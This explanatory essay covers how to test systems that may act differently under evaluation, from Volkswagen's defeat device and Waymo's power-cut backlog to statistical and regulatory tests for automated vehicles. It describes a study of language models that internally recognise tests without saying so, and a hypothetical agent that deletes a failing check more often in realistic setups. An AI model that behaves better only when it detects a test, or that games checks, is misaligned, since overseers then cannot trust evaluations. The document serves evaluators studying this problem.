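Some systems pass an accurate test and then behave differently in use. In September 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard in normal driving. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars sold in the United States. Volkswagen admitted using the software after researchers at West Virginia University raised questions in an independent analysis and the regulators demanded an explanation.

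Repeating an official emissions test won't expose a car whose software recognizes the test. A tester has to change something that identifies the test but shouldn't affect the result. If the software looks for a steering wheel that never moves, the tester could run the engine at the same speeds and loads while turning the wheel. If emissions then rise sharply, the car is responding to the test itself.

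Unlike Volkswagen's software, which followed a deliberate rule, a language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six models whose internal activations they could read. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, the model read that it was talking to a real user in one version and to an AI evaluator in the other. They averaged the differences in activations to get a direction that contrasted "test" with "real use", then checked whether it separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test.

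The models' internal signals distinguished real conversations from test questions moderately well. Given one of each, the signal from each model's best layer told them apart more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models rarely mentioned being tested. A second language model, acting as judge, found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

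A tester therefore can't rule out that a model recognized a test just because it never says so. But the 70% figure doesn't prove that the models had identified a test, because real conversations and honesty questions also differ in topic and style. Choosing the best of many layers probably raised the figure too. The study didn't measure whether the models behaved better when their activations looked more test-like.

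How often researchers report such remarks depends on how they count them. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. Under the scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026), a false alarm is better than a missed case, and comments about a "sandbox" or an artificial scenario count. A higher rate under that guide therefore wouldn't show that a model recognises tests more often.

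Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether an advanced model was misaligned, because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable.

To find out whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, a tester can vary the signs that the situation is artificial. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and could cheat by deleting the check that the program fails. Two versions of the task use the same program and instructions. The artificial version has a company called Example Corp, empty email folders and files that all date from the same minute, while the realistic version has an ordinary company name, old emails and files from several years. If the agent deleted the check in 2% of 500 artificial runs and 9% of 500 realistic runs, the difference would be 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about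 4 to 10.

The extra emails might have distracted the agent, so the tester needs a third version that adds just as much text but still looks artificial. If the agent deletes the check in 2% of those runs as well, distraction is an unlikely explanation. The tester can then add the signs of artificiality one at a time to see which ones the agent responds to.

If the two original versions give the same result, being tested may not affect the agent's decision, or the agent may have recognised both as tests. The tester can ask fresh copies of the model how likely each version is to be a test. If the copies rate both as equally likely, the comparison hasn't shown much. The tester can also alter the model's activations directly. Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the "test" side and found that models remarked on testing more often, but strong changes made one model return empty answers.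 A tester who pushes a model towards "real use" would have to check that it can still do the task.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and that Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

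Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop and occasionally ask for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and sent the cars back to their depots in waves.

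A test with one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well, because the outcome depended on how many cars needed an answer at the same time. As an invented example, suppose a team can answer ten requests a minute. If two arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 15 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute, and after half an hour a new request has 150 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. Woods describes this kind of saturation, which a tester can't observe by studying cars one at a time.

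Waymo says that its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. Those cuts produced only a few simultaneous requests. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Treating each car as independent would make this difficult.

Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't give a failure rate, because the company doesn't report how many cars waited too long. After the power cut, it began giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Fewer confirmation requests should shorten the backlog, but the company had introduced them out of caution. A test of the change should therefore put many cars and dark signals into one simulation, and count unsafe crossings as well as delays.

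### What a series of clean runs supports

Suppose the delivery robot completes 300 deliveries without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

For $p = 1\%$ the chance is 4.9%, and for any higher rate it is smaller still. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For $n$ clean runs, the limit is

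$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 30 clean runs put the rate below about 10%. One failure in 300 runs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation requires deliveries drawn at random from real use. If all 300 take place in a simulator, the 1% limit applies only to deliveries in the simulator. If the system can tell when it is being tested, the limit applies only to its behaviour in tests.

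The runs must also be independent. Suppose the tester makes ten deliveries on each of 30 streets, and the street alone determines whether the robot fails. The nine repeat deliveries on each street then add no information, and the limit is about 10% instead of 1%. Events that affect a whole fleet cause a similar problem. Thousands of trips on days with normal power provide little evidence about a day when hundreds of cars need help at once.

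Scenarios chosen by a search aren't drawn at random from real use, so they don't support such a limit. Suppose the robot always fails in 2% of real situations. The chance that 300 randomly drawn runs would all miss them is only 0.2%. If a search instead spends 270 of its 300 runs near a boundary somewhere else and draws only 30 at random, the chance that it finds no failure is 55%. The tester can still calculate a limit from the 30 random runs, but it is about 10%.

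The estimated failure rate can also be too high. If the search concentrated on situations that really are harder than ordinary ones, 300 clean runs would suggest a failure rate well below 1% in ordinary use. But the tester can't say how far below without knowing how the search selected its scenarios.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage measures estimate how much of the range of possible situations the tests have included. A simple one is the share of a checklist that the tests cover. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 types of traffic conflict from a large US study of human drivers, such as rear-end near-collisions and turns across another car's path. People label short clips of driving by the types they contain, and a vision-language model learns from those labels to label many more. A smaller model then learns to predict the labels from data that the car's perception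 software has already calculated, so it needs little enough extra computation to use on a large fleet's recordings.

Yildiz and colleagues describe another coverage measure, which estimates the area of road that could have affected the car, given its movement and what its sensors detected. A different measure shows whether the tests have exercised the variables that the driving software uses to make decisions. A pairwise design is also a coverage measure, since it guarantees that every pair of factor levels appears in at least one test.

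Tests can score high on any of these measures and still leave out the factor that matters. The conflict list comes from people driving their own cars, who never wait for a remote worker's permission to cross a junction. A company could record all 95 types and still have no test of a backlog like the one in San Francisco. Coverage also counts a situation whether or not the system handled it well.

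Test records can give a rough estimate of how likely the next conflict is to be of a type not yet recorded. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of observations. If 14 types appear once each in 2,000 recorded conflicts, the chance is about 0.7%. This assumes that future conflicts come from the same conditions as past ones, so it wouldn't have predicted the effects of a citywide power cut.

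### What rules for automated vehicles require

Some rules specify the decision a car must make in a given scenario. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that drive in slow motorway traffic, originally required a car to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is more than

$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds}$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second for a delay before full braking. The other vehicle's sideways movement also has to have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, it must avoid the collision when it has more than 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. A tester can search for the gap at which the car starts to collide and check that it is shorter than this.

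The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to consider the scenarios relevant to where the vehicle will operate. Approval involves physical tests and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it must show that the simulation is credible. Manufacturers must also report safety problems after the vehicle enters service, and these reports can reveal factors that nobody thought to vary in the tests.

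The regulation mentions an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of non-stop driving by 1,000 cars. If a software update during that time changed how the cars decide, the earlier hours would count only if the manufacturer could show that the update hadn't made the cars less safe.
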